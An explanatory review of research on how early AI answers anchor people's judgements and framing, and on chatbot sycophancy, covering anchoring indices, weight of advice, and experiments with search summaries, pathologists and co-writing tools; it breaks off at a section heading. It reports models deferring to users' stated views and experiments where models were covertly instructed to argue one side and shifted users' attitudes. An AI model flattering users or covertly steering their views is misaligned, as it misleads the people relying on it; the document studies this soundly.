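# Does early AI input anchor people's thinking and amplify their biases?

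## What do anchoring, framing and sycophancy mean, and how are they measured?

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number, answer or idea on a later judgement, whether or not that influence is justified. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with numbers that an experimenter supplied. It now matters more in practice because people increasingly ask AI chatbots about decisions before they have made up their minds.

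Suppose a manager has to choose between two suppliers, one cheaper and one more reliable. She pastes both offers into a chatbot and asks which to take. It favours the cheaper one, and she rereads the offers with that answer in mind, so the AI's answer shapes hers. If she had instead said she was leaning towards the reliable supplier and asked whether that made sense, the chatbot might well have favoured that one, even though the offers were the same. Her leaning would then have shaped the AI's answer, which would have looked to her like a second opinion.

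### Anchors and frames

*Judgment under Uncertainty*, published in 1974 by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, describes the classic anchoring experiment. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. The number was unrelated to the United Nations, and everyone had watched it come off a wheel. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

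Their explanation was that people start from the initial value, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time to work out only the first few steps, and they anchored on the result. So when a manager makes her own estimate before consulting an AI, that estimate is also an anchor.

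The basic anchoring effect is easy to reproduce. *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships*, a study of anchoring and personality, found the effect on every estimation question it used. For example, guesses of Leonardo da Vinci's birth year averaged 1487 after a low anchor and 1616 after a high one.

The chatbot's reply may also lead the manager to see her decision as a trade-off between price and reliability, to consider only these two suppliers, or to assume that she should sign a contract now rather than next year. A frame is what a person takes the problem to be, meaning the question asked, the options considered and the assumptions taken as given. In the best-known demonstration, *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman offered people a choice between saving 200 lives for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving 600.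 Most chose the certain 200, although the expected number of survivors was the same. A second group read the same options described as deaths, with a choice between 400 people dying for certain and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. Most of this group chose the gamble. To detect a change of frame, researchers have to compare people's choices, or the options and questions they come up with, because there is often no numerical estimate to track.

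Confirmation bias means seeking, noticing or favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the research, stresses that this selectivity is usually unwitting and appears even when people have no stake in the answer. One of his examples is a task from 1960 by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which the experimenter gives the triplet 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind it. People tend to guess "successive even numbers" and then test the guess with more successive even numbers. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", every such test gets a yes, and they never find out that they are wrong. A manager who asks a chatbot only for the advantages of her favourite supplier is running the same kind of test.

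### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or build on a user's view when the evidence does not warrant it. Looser definitions omit the condition about evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), for instance, counts any tendency to give answers that fit what the user believes or seems to believe, and adds only that this often makes the answers less truthful. The condition matters because some agreement is reasonable. If the manager mentions that the cheap supplier missed two deliveries last year, the AI's answer should change. *BASIL* (2025), which proposes a statistical method for measuring sycophancy, treats separating this sensible updating from deference as a central difficulty of the field.

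Researchers usually measure sycophancy by asking a model the same question twice, once plainly and once with the user's opinion added, and counting how often the answer changes to match that opinion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did this with multiple-choice questions and found large differences between current models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time.

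The researchers also attributed the same positions to trustworthy sources, such as an expert, a textbook or the result from a lookup tool. Opus 5 again changed its answer less often, 27% of the time compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though in half of the test questions the model had started out wrong and the added claim was correct. A low sycophancy score can therefore partly reflect a model that rarely changes its answer for anyone, so it should be reported with a score for how well the model responds to good evidence.

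### Influence and bias

The same caution applies to people. If the AI is right and the manager was wrong, moving towards the AI's answer is an improvement. A study that only reports that people shifted has measured influence, and researchers can't call the shift harmful unless they know which answers were correct.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) could make that check in *Who Goes First?*. They had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays of dogs with help from an AI tool. Some saw the tool's output from the start, and others saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The "right answer" is most trustworthy for abnormalities on which experts tend to agree. On these, the radiologists who saw the output from the start were slightly more accurate than the others when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).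 The gaps and the groups are small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they show why an average can mislead, because the AI's stronger influence on the first group helped in some cases and hurt in others, and the two effects partly cancelled out.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. A strict measure counts only cases where a person had the right answer and then gave it up. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls such a case a negative consultation. In the study, pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. A negative consultation was therefore a correct first estimate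 followed by a wrong AI prediction and a wrong final estimate.

Suppose an AI is right nine times out of ten and a user with no special knowledge always follows it. The tenth case counts as overreliance, yet it's hard to say what the user should have done differently. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about models, arguing that whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on the outcome. For people, the sensible compromise is to judge by outcomes over many cases and to ask whether anything in the case could have warned them. Many everyday decisions don't allow even that. Someone who chooses between two suppliers, for example, never learns how the other would have done, so a study of such choices can often measure influence and little else.

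### Measuring the pull

When the answers are numbers, the most common measure is the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the manager first guesses that a delivery will take 40 days, the AI's estimate is 60 and she settles on 50, she has moved 10 of the 20 days toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it outright, and a negative weight means she moved away from it.

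The numbers normally come from a judge-advisor experiment, in which the participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026). A yes-or-no answer can't move partway toward the advice, so for those questions researchers count how often people switch.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that the formula has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, a small change can produce a large weight. Someone who starts at 58, sees advice of 60 and ends at 63 gets a weight of 2.5, though they raised their answer by only five. Researchers often cut such values back to 1, which can hide how far someone moved past the advice.

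What weight would be reasonable? Rearranging the formula shows that the final answer is a weighted average:

final = (1 − w) × initial + w × advice

Suppose that neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, and that the two have independence, meaning that neither was formed with knowledge of the other, so that their errors are less likely to coincide. If the errors really are unrelated, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

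w = P² / (P² + A²)

where P is the typical size of the person's error and A that of the advice. With equally good estimates this gives 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the person's, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. A heavy weight on a good AI is therefore no sign of bias, and a light one may be a mistake.

Most research on advice has found that people adjust their estimates too little. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average shift of about 30% of the way towards the advice, when about 50% would generally be rational for independent, well-meant advice. People who work with an AI can shift much further. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the estimated weight on one AI's recommendations was 0.65, with a wide uncertainty range (0.42 to 0.79), and the final forecasts were more accurate on average than the first ones. *Right, No Matter Why*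 (2023) summarises older experiments in which people moved almost 50% of the way towards advice they considered perfect, about 30% towards average advice and still about 10% towards bad advice. The shift towards bad advice is more worrying because people had reason to distrust it, which makes it much closer to the wheel of fortune effect.

Weight of advice can only be calculated if people give an estimate before seeing the AI's answer. When the answer is on the screen from the beginning, there is no such estimate, so experiments that vary when people see it have to compare how often each group ends up agreeing with the AI. In the X-ray study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output at once and on 89% when they saw it afterwards. Most abnormalities are absent from most X-rays, and a radiologist and an AI will agree about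 that without any influence, so anchoring has to be measured by the difference between the groups rather than by either rate alone.

The anchoring index also does without first estimates. It comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, who began by asking one group for estimates with no anchor. They then gave other people a low anchor or a high one, set at the 15th and 85th percentiles of what the first group had said, so that the anchors were extreme but not absurd. The index compares the middle estimates of the two anchored groups:

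anchoring index = (high-anchor group's median − low-anchor group's median) / (high anchor − low anchor)

With anchors of 20 and 80 and median estimates of 35 and 59, the index is 24 / 60, or 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune experiment, the index is 20 / 55, or about 0.36.

The same formula works on language models, so it can also measure the second direction of influence. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reported an average index of about 0.45 for GPT-4, compared with 0.61 in a study of people. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites more recent work that finds similar effects in estimation, negotiation and decision tasks. So a figure that the manager mentions in passing could shift an AI's estimate even if she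 never asks it to agree with her.

The index and the weight of advice are similar measures. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a version of the anchoring test in which each person first estimates freely and then sees an anchor set at between 0.2 and 1.8 times their own estimate. The score is again how far the person moves towards the anchor, as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. The two measures differ mostly in the kind of number people see. An arbitrary anchor deserves no weight, so any movement towards it is bias, but an AI's advice usually deserves some weight, and it is hard to decide how much.

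### Who goes first, and who knows

In the AI-first order, a person sees the AI's answer before or while first looking at the problem. In the person-first order, the person records a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Disclosure is separate from order and means telling the AI one's own view before it answers. If the manager writes down "the reliable one" privately and then asks the AI a neutral question, she has gone first without disclosing her view, so it can't anchor the AI's answer. Disclosure can also be accidental. Asking why the reliable supplier is the better choice reveals her preference as surely as stating it.

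There are three questions to answer. The first is whether early AI input pulls people's judgements and frames towards it, including when the input is wrong. The second is whether exchanges with an AI reinforce people's existing beliefs more than exchanges with other people do. Here researchers look for polarisation, which is movement further in the direction of one's initial leaning, so that people who started apart end further apart, or for the reverse, depolarisation. An experiment that compares a chatbot with no conversation can show that the chatbot polarises, but not that it polarises more than a colleague would. The third is whether it helps for people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's input. Lower agreement with the AI is weak evidence that it does, since people who go first may also be rejecting correct advice.

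## Does an AI answer seen early pull a person's judgement towards it?

People who see an AI's answer before giving their own tend to end up closer to it. Much of this shift looks like ordinary trust in a useful source. Seeing the answer early increases the shift in some experiments and hardly at all in others. The evidence below covers judgements such as estimates, ratings and stated attitudes, not the ideas and options that people come up with.

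### Summaries on search and shopping pages

Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether such summaries change people's views. In a preregistered experiment, they showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had twelve results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About 400 people saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the same twelve results and was told to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

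Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. Those who saw a benefits summary had attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than the control group, and those who saw a harms summary were 0.40 points less favourable. The two groups were therefore almost 0.8 points apart after seeing the same underlying results. The overall tests also found effects on people's intentions, such as whether to drink raw milk, and on their support for related policies, but only the harms group clearly differed from the control group on these outcomes, by about a third of a point. The estimates for the benefits group were 0.15 and 0.06 points, which could easily be chance.

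Where the summary appeared on the page mattered much less than whether it appeared at all. Attitudes were further in the summary's direction when it was at the top rather than in the middle, by 0.15 points for a benefits summary and 0.26 points for a harms summary. Only the difference for the harms summary was statistically reliable by itself. Xu and colleagues found no reliable effect of position on intentions or policy views. However, this is a fairly weak test of order, because a reader can look at a prominent box first wherever it is on the page.

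The shift wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants didn't know that the researchers had ordered one-sided summaries, and they may have assumed that the AI summaries reflected where most of the evidence pointed. Still, someone who read the whole page carefully had little reason to shift, because the summaries added no facts and the results were balanced. The study also didn't test one-sided summaries by a human writer, and repeating one side's points might have had the same effect whoever wrote them.

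In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) controlled the order more tightly. Their 278 participants rated four Amazon products on five-point scales after reading each product's description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and once more after seeing the other. The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing the judgements in Amazon's real ones. According to their statistical model, a summary shifted people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when they saw it before the reviews and by about 0.4 when they saw it afterwards. The reviews shifted attitudes by about the same amount whether people saw them first or second.

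Some of that difference makes sense, because a summary tells you little after you have read four reviews, while reviews add detail to a summary. People who saw the AI summary first still changed their minds after reading the reviews. Wang and colleagues describe the first source as an anchor, but they compared how much each source changed people's ratings rather than the final ratings, so it's unclear how much of the summary's early influence remained at the end. On a real website, people may never read the reviews that could correct that influence. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary in a search are less likely to click on the links below.

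Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries. The AI summary moved them more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16%. (A person can of course be moved by something and still think it unhelpful, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.)

### Pathologists and an AI's estimate

Expertise doesn't remove the pull. The tumour-cell study by Rosbach and colleagues had 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, and most had more than 15 years of experience. Each assessed the same 20 images without and then with the AI's estimate. To measure the movement, the researchers used a variant of the weight of advice:

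normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The average normalised weight was 0.51. A ten-second countdown, used for half of the images, raised it from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers also modelled each final estimate as a combination of the expert's own first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44.

Both measures probably overstate somewhat how much weight the experts gave the AI. The normalised weight can never be negative, so it counts any movement as movement towards the AI. Suppose an expert first says 40, the AI says 60 and the expert ends at 30. The ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, because the expert moved away, but the normalised weight is 0.25. Also, nobody repeated the task without the AI. Experts who look at the same image two weeks later will often give a different number anyway, and the formula counts that change as influence.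 The fitted model has a subtler version of this problem, because a fresh estimate and a good AI's prediction both tend to be near the truth and would resemble each other even if the expert ignored the AI.

Even if the experts did give the AI's prediction about half the weight, that wouldn't prove anchoring, because it's reasonable to weight two sources about equally when they are about equally good. The AI's prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 of the 531 cases compared (56%). Without time pressure, the average error also fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

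The same goes for any experiment in which people give a first estimate, see advice and then revise. The first estimate is also an anchor, so a large shift towards the AI may mean only that people weren't very attached to their own number.

Cases where the AI was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate are more revealing. The fitted weight on the AI was 0.30 in those cases, compared with 0.74 when the AI was closer. Some of that gap would appear even if the experts couldn't tell good advice from bad, because their first estimates tended to be poor when the AI was closer, and a second look would often have improved them without any help. The 0.30 is harder to explain that way. The screen showed which cells the AI had detected, so the experts had some means of catching its errors. When judging whether a sample fell above or below the 25% threshold, they switched from a correct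 answer to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one in 29. The AI made their estimates more accurate on average but slightly worsened the decisions that depended on the threshold.

Human advice seems to have the same effect. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave a human expert's recommendation an estimated weight of 0.55, the same as they gave one of the two AI tools. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines data from an earlier experiment in which identical advice was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, and finds that people updated in much the same way under both labels.

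### Numbers that deserve no weight

Researchers can isolate anchoring by using numbers that are useless as evidence. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, did this with 289 people and eight estimation questions, such as the length of the Nile. The anchors were deliberately much too high or too low, and they didn't come from an AI. One group saw the anchor, then read background information and gave an estimate. The other group read the background first, then saw the anchor and gave an estimate. Nobody recorded an estimate before seeing the anchor.

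Wu and colleagues found that a useless anchor had more influence on people who saw it before the background information than on those who saw it after. Their index divides the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor. If the anchor is 20, the truth is 60 and someone answers 40, the index is 0.5. Lower values mean stronger anchoring, the reverse of Jacowitz and Kahneman's index. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background and 0.68 when it came after. If this carries over to AI advice, a manager who reads a chatbot's cost estimate before opening the suppliers' offers will stay closer to that estimate than one who reads the offers first.

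The study is a preprint and calls for some caution. Wu and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.52 and present it as confirming their theory, which predicted 0.35 to 0.55. But their reported averages and spreads give an effect of about 0.79, well above that range. The theory includes a proof that language models which process text from left to right cannot avoid anchoring, and it extends the idea to people by analogy with the limits of working memory. Even if the proof is sound, it shows only that an anchor has some influence on such a model, not that the influence is large enough to matter, and it proves nothing about people.

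### Why people move

There are at least four explanations for the pull, and they disagree about whether it is a bias at all.

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, Tversky and Kahneman's own account of anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust too little. It would explain two findings about human advice. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies in which the advice was near the middle of what people would say on their own. People who saw it first gave fewer estimates close to it than people who had already formed an opinion, so early advice doesn't always attract people more strongly than late advice. *Some Advice on Advice*, a research summary from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people who saw advice first were also swayed more by bad advice. If people start from the advice and adjust,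 they would move off a number that was already good and not move far enough from a bad one. Researchers could test this with an AI by varying the quality of its answers and looking for the same combination.

Another possible explanation is selective search, in which people who have seen the AI's answer may notice and remember the evidence that supports it. This is confirmation bias, with the AI supplying the initial belief. It fits the finding by Wu and colleagues, because an anchor can only affect how people read if they see it before they read. Insufficient adjustment fits less well, since both groups had the anchor in mind when they began to estimate, and the group that had seen it more recently was less affected. Recording which documents people open and which facts they recall would test selective search directly. Xu and colleagues used a static page with links that didn't work, so they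 couldn't observe what people would have chosen to read. Rader and colleagues found that people who saw advice first were more likely to look for additional cues and to judge the advice unfavourably, which doesn't fit a search for support.

People who follow an AI's answer may simply be trusting a good source. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) raises this objection to a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which workers used an AI's help to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which it was. They then reversed some of its predictions in the real test, which reduced its accuracy to 58%. Workers who had more time disagreed more often with the reversed predictions, which the researchers took as a sign of reduced anchoring. Collins finds it odd to call people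 biased for believing what the experimenters told them. In a second experiment, the arrangements that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones, so overall accuracy barely changed.

If trust were the whole explanation, people would ignore a number they knew was random, but in the wheel of fortune experiment they didn't. The order of information also wouldn't matter once people had seen all of it, but Wu and colleagues found that it did. Both studies used arbitrary numbers, though, so trust may still explain most of the movement towards an AI's real advice.

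Finally, people may accept the AI's answer to save effort, though averages can hide this. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) describes two steps in taking advice, deciding whether to use it and then how far to move towards it. Across its experiments, people changed their answer after AI advice in only 34% to 55% of cases. An average weight of 0.5 could therefore come from people who mostly ignore the advice or adopt it outright, with few weighing it carefully. If people do adopt it to save effort, the pull should grow under time pressure and shrink when they have more at stake.

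The time-pressure result from Rosbach and colleagues seems to support this, but reasonable trust in the AI would produce it too. The countdown also raised the experts' average unaided error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. If the AI's typical error was 13.6 points throughout, the formula for the best weight on independent advice gives 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, a rise as large as the one the researchers observed.

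A better experiment would give everyone the same number and the same documents, but tell some people that the number is an AI's estimate and others that it is random. Movement towards the number among people told it is random would be anchoring, and any extra movement among those told it came from an AI would reflect trust. The experiment would also show the number to some people before the documents and to others after them, and record what they read. This would help to show whether seeing the number first leads people to save effort or to search selectively. People saving effort should read less of everything, while people searching selectively should read mainly what agrees with the number.

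## Does early AI input change how a person frames the problem?

Early AI input affects which ideas and arguments people put forward, and it can make them far less willing to say they don't know. It is less clear whether it changes how they frame the problem, because few experiments measure that directly.

A change in how someone frames a problem is harder to detect than a change in a numerical estimate. If a chatbot's reply stops the manager from thinking of a third supplier, nothing she writes down will show it. Researchers therefore measure framing indirectly, by how many ideas a person produces, how many different kinds there are, how rare each idea is among the other participants, and how closely it resembles what the AI suggested. When people write arguments, researchers count the points on each side. These measures miss any option that a person considered but didn't write down.

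The most direct test is *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, by Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025). They illustrate reframing with an office where employees complain about slow lifts. Faster lifts would be unsafe, but a designer who sees the problem as a frustrating wait can improve the waiting area instead. In the experiment, 280 people with design experience tried to reframe similar problems, such as a growing team that can't agree on where to have lunch. Some worked alone, while others used GPT-4o to chat freely, generate ready-made frames or follow a step-by-step process. Expert designers then rated each person's favourite frame without knowing how it was produced.

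Experts' ratings of novelty and usefulness did not differ reliably between people with and without the AI. Among those who used it, people who understood reframing well produced more novel frames than people who didn't. But the ratings measured quality, and a group can produce equally good frames that are very similar. Shin and colleagues dropped participants who were assigned the AI but didn't use it, which weakens the randomized comparison. They also didn't vary when the AI gave its input.

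### Is the question still open?

How a person frames a problem includes whether they still treat the question as unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers picked details so minor that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question, and a blank or random typing counted as declining.

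| Experiment | How the AI's answer appeared | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, pre-recorded | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, pre-recorded | 17% (21% if paid for accuracy) | 1% (2%) |
| 3 | On request, pre-recorded | 32% (41%) | 2% (8%) |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% (39%) | 1% (7%) |

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without the AI were right 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2%. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's answers must have replaced some correct answers people would have given on their own. Only the second experiment measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

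In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Payment made people ask the AI less often. In the third experiment, for example, they asked it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Payment also raised accuracy among those with the AI by five to seven percentage points, but they still declined to answer at most 8% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" when the AI was available, but they found no reliable evidence of this.

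With those payments, answering makes sense only if you think you're more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI did think so, since their average confidence was about 74 even when money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But the threshold may not have changed, because if people believed the AI, they would have felt confident enough to answer anyway.

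Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that this reliance can't be sensible because the advice was wrong. That goes too far, and Collins objected to the student-prediction experiment for much the same reason. Participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat the AI, and several newer models often answered most of them correctly. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about everyday use. No group received the same wrong answers from a person, so a confident friend might have had the same effect. The experiments do show that people stopped treating these questions as open once an answer was available, even when they hadn't asked for one.

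### Having ideas before or after the AI's

*Timing Matters*, by Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), is the closest test of how the timing of AI input affects open-ended tasks. They asked 60 people to think of points supporting a health claim, for example that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

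The researchers scored how much the wording of each person's ideas overlapped with the AI's. The average was 0.90 for people who had the AI from the start and 0.65 for those who began alone, a fairly large difference (about three-quarters of a standard deviation). People who began alone also produced more ideas, 5.6 against 3.9, but the groups were so small that this gap could be due to chance. The variety of each person's ideas did not differ reliably between the groups.

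The study's design caused some of the difference in overlap. The three ideas people wrote before seeing the AI's output couldn't have been copied from it, so they would lower the average overlap even if everyone relied on the AI just as heavily afterwards. To find out whether thinking of ideas first makes people rely less on the AI later, researchers would have to score only the ideas people added once the AI was available.

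The effects on how people felt about the work were clearer. On seven-point scales, people who began alone rated their ownership of the ideas at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for the others, and their autonomy at 4.4, compared with 3.4. They also gave themselves more credit and the AI less. People may defend an idea harder if they feel it is theirs, though Qin and colleagues didn't test that.

An older line of research calls the narrowing of ideas around an example design fixation. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, brought it to image generators. They gave 60 people with some visual design experience 20 minutes to sketch characters for a friendly chatbot, and showed everyone an example robot with 14 distinctive features. A third of them worked unaided, a third could search Google Images and a third could use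 the image generator Midjourney. The fixation score was the share of the 14 features that turned up in a sketch. Raters also sorted the sketches into groups of similar ideas, and scored originality by how few other people had the same sort of idea:

originality = 1 − (other participants with an idea in the same group / all other participants)

People who used Midjourney copied more of the example than people who worked unaided. The increase was nearly as large for people who used Google Images, which suggests that much of the effect came from looking at pictures rather than from AI. The AI group scored only about 0.03 lower for originality on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference the researchers call negligible, and there was only weak evidence that the group produced fewer ideas.

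The prompts help explain the copying. Two-thirds of them contained words from the brief or words such as "robot", and participants' sketches tended to share more features with the example when Midjourney's images did. In those cases the participant had supplied the frame and the AI had built on it, as chatbots often do with the assumptions in a question. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also describe "fixation displacement", in which people move away from the original example but then fixate on the AI's images. One participant typed "goddess", drew a woman's face and then drew close variations of Midjourney's images.

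### Which arguments come up

An AI can also influence which considerations people raise. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and the rest received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed, out of participants' view, to argue for one side.

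People who wrote with a slanted AI assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote unaided. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The shifts in attitude were small in both directions (about 0.2 standard deviations). Laziness doesn't fully explain the assistant's influence, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the posts of people who took four to six minutes still leaned its way. Only 10% of the people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

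Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study's publication in March 2026, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift in their attitudes. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions shifted attitudes more than reading arguments did. If so, the effect probably depends on writing the arguments into one's own text as well as on their content.

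*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had determined which ideas they considered. A person can therefore agree with every sentence in a text and still have considered a lopsided set of ideas. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, though. Its assistant was also deliberately opinionated, like those in the other co-writing experiments, so an ordinary chatbot should usually have a milder effect.

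Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a chatbot that had not been given an opinion to promote. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in exchange for lawsuits being dropped. They had seven documents of mixed relevance and reliability, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. They could use the chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about their trustworthiness, and lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition.

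When people had only 10 minutes, early access to the chatbot helped them write better essays, which scored 3.8 on average, compared with 2.75 for people with no chatbot. When people had 30 minutes, those who started with the chatbot tended to score lower than those who started alone, but Zhi and colleagues describe this only as a trend. They did find that people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

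They also measured how one-sided each essay was by taking the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. Among people with 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot for only the last 10 minutes wrote more balanced essays than those who never had it, with about as many arguments. So the AI seems to have broadened their view after they had read the documents themselves. This doesn't show that late access is better than early access, because the reliable difference was between late access and no access.

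### When the AI adds options

Early AI input can also broaden how a person frames a problem. A chatbot might suggest that the manager with two offers split the order between the suppliers, an option she may never have considered. In *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), people examined more distinct ideas with a tool built for brainstorming than with ChatGPT, and several were surprised by directions they wouldn't have thought of. Because the experiment compared two AI tools, it shows that a tool's design matters, but not whether either tool is better than working alone. An exploratory analysis in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) also suggests that design matters, since ideas became less diverse when the AI made suggestions or led the work, but not when it asked the person questions.

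The evidence that AI narrows an individual's ideas is fairly thin. Qin and colleagues found no reliable difference in variety, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues saw an uncertain drop. There is better evidence that AI makes different people's ideas more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that people working with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks than people without it (by 0.27 standard deviations), but the diversity of ideas fell by much more (0.86). In an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to AI story ideas led to stories that readers judged more creative, especially from less creative writers, but that were more alike.

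These findings are compatible. Suppose ten managers each think of three options, and there are 20 different options among them. If a chatbot leads every manager to the same five, each has more options than before, but the group has only five instead of 20. That may well help a manager making a single decision, but it hurts a company or profession that relies on its members to think of different things.

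AI doesn't always make people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people with high exposure to AI ideas submitted a more varied set of ideas than the control group, whether or not they knew the ideas they saw came from an AI. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that creators who adopted image generators contributed novel ideas faster than those who didn't, but people who adopt a new tool may be more adventurous to begin with.

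The mixed results may partly reflect how similar the AI's suggestions are from person to person. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of AI-generated product ideas, found that the AI's ideas were less diverse than people's, but that diversity recovered when a person first identified a specific problem for the AI to solve. Giving the model varied, relevant starting points worked just as well. If this holds more widely, people who define the problem before asking for solutions get more varied suggestions, mainly because they give the AI different starting points.

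## Why do chatbots tend to accept the assumptions a person brings?

Chatbots are agreeable partly because their training rewards answers that people like. This explains their agreement and praise better than it explains why they so often fail to question doubtful assumptions, which seems to start earlier in training. Leaving an assumption unquestioned can mislead people even when the chatbot says nothing false, because examples chosen to fit a person's guess look like evidence for it.

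### Three kinds of agreement

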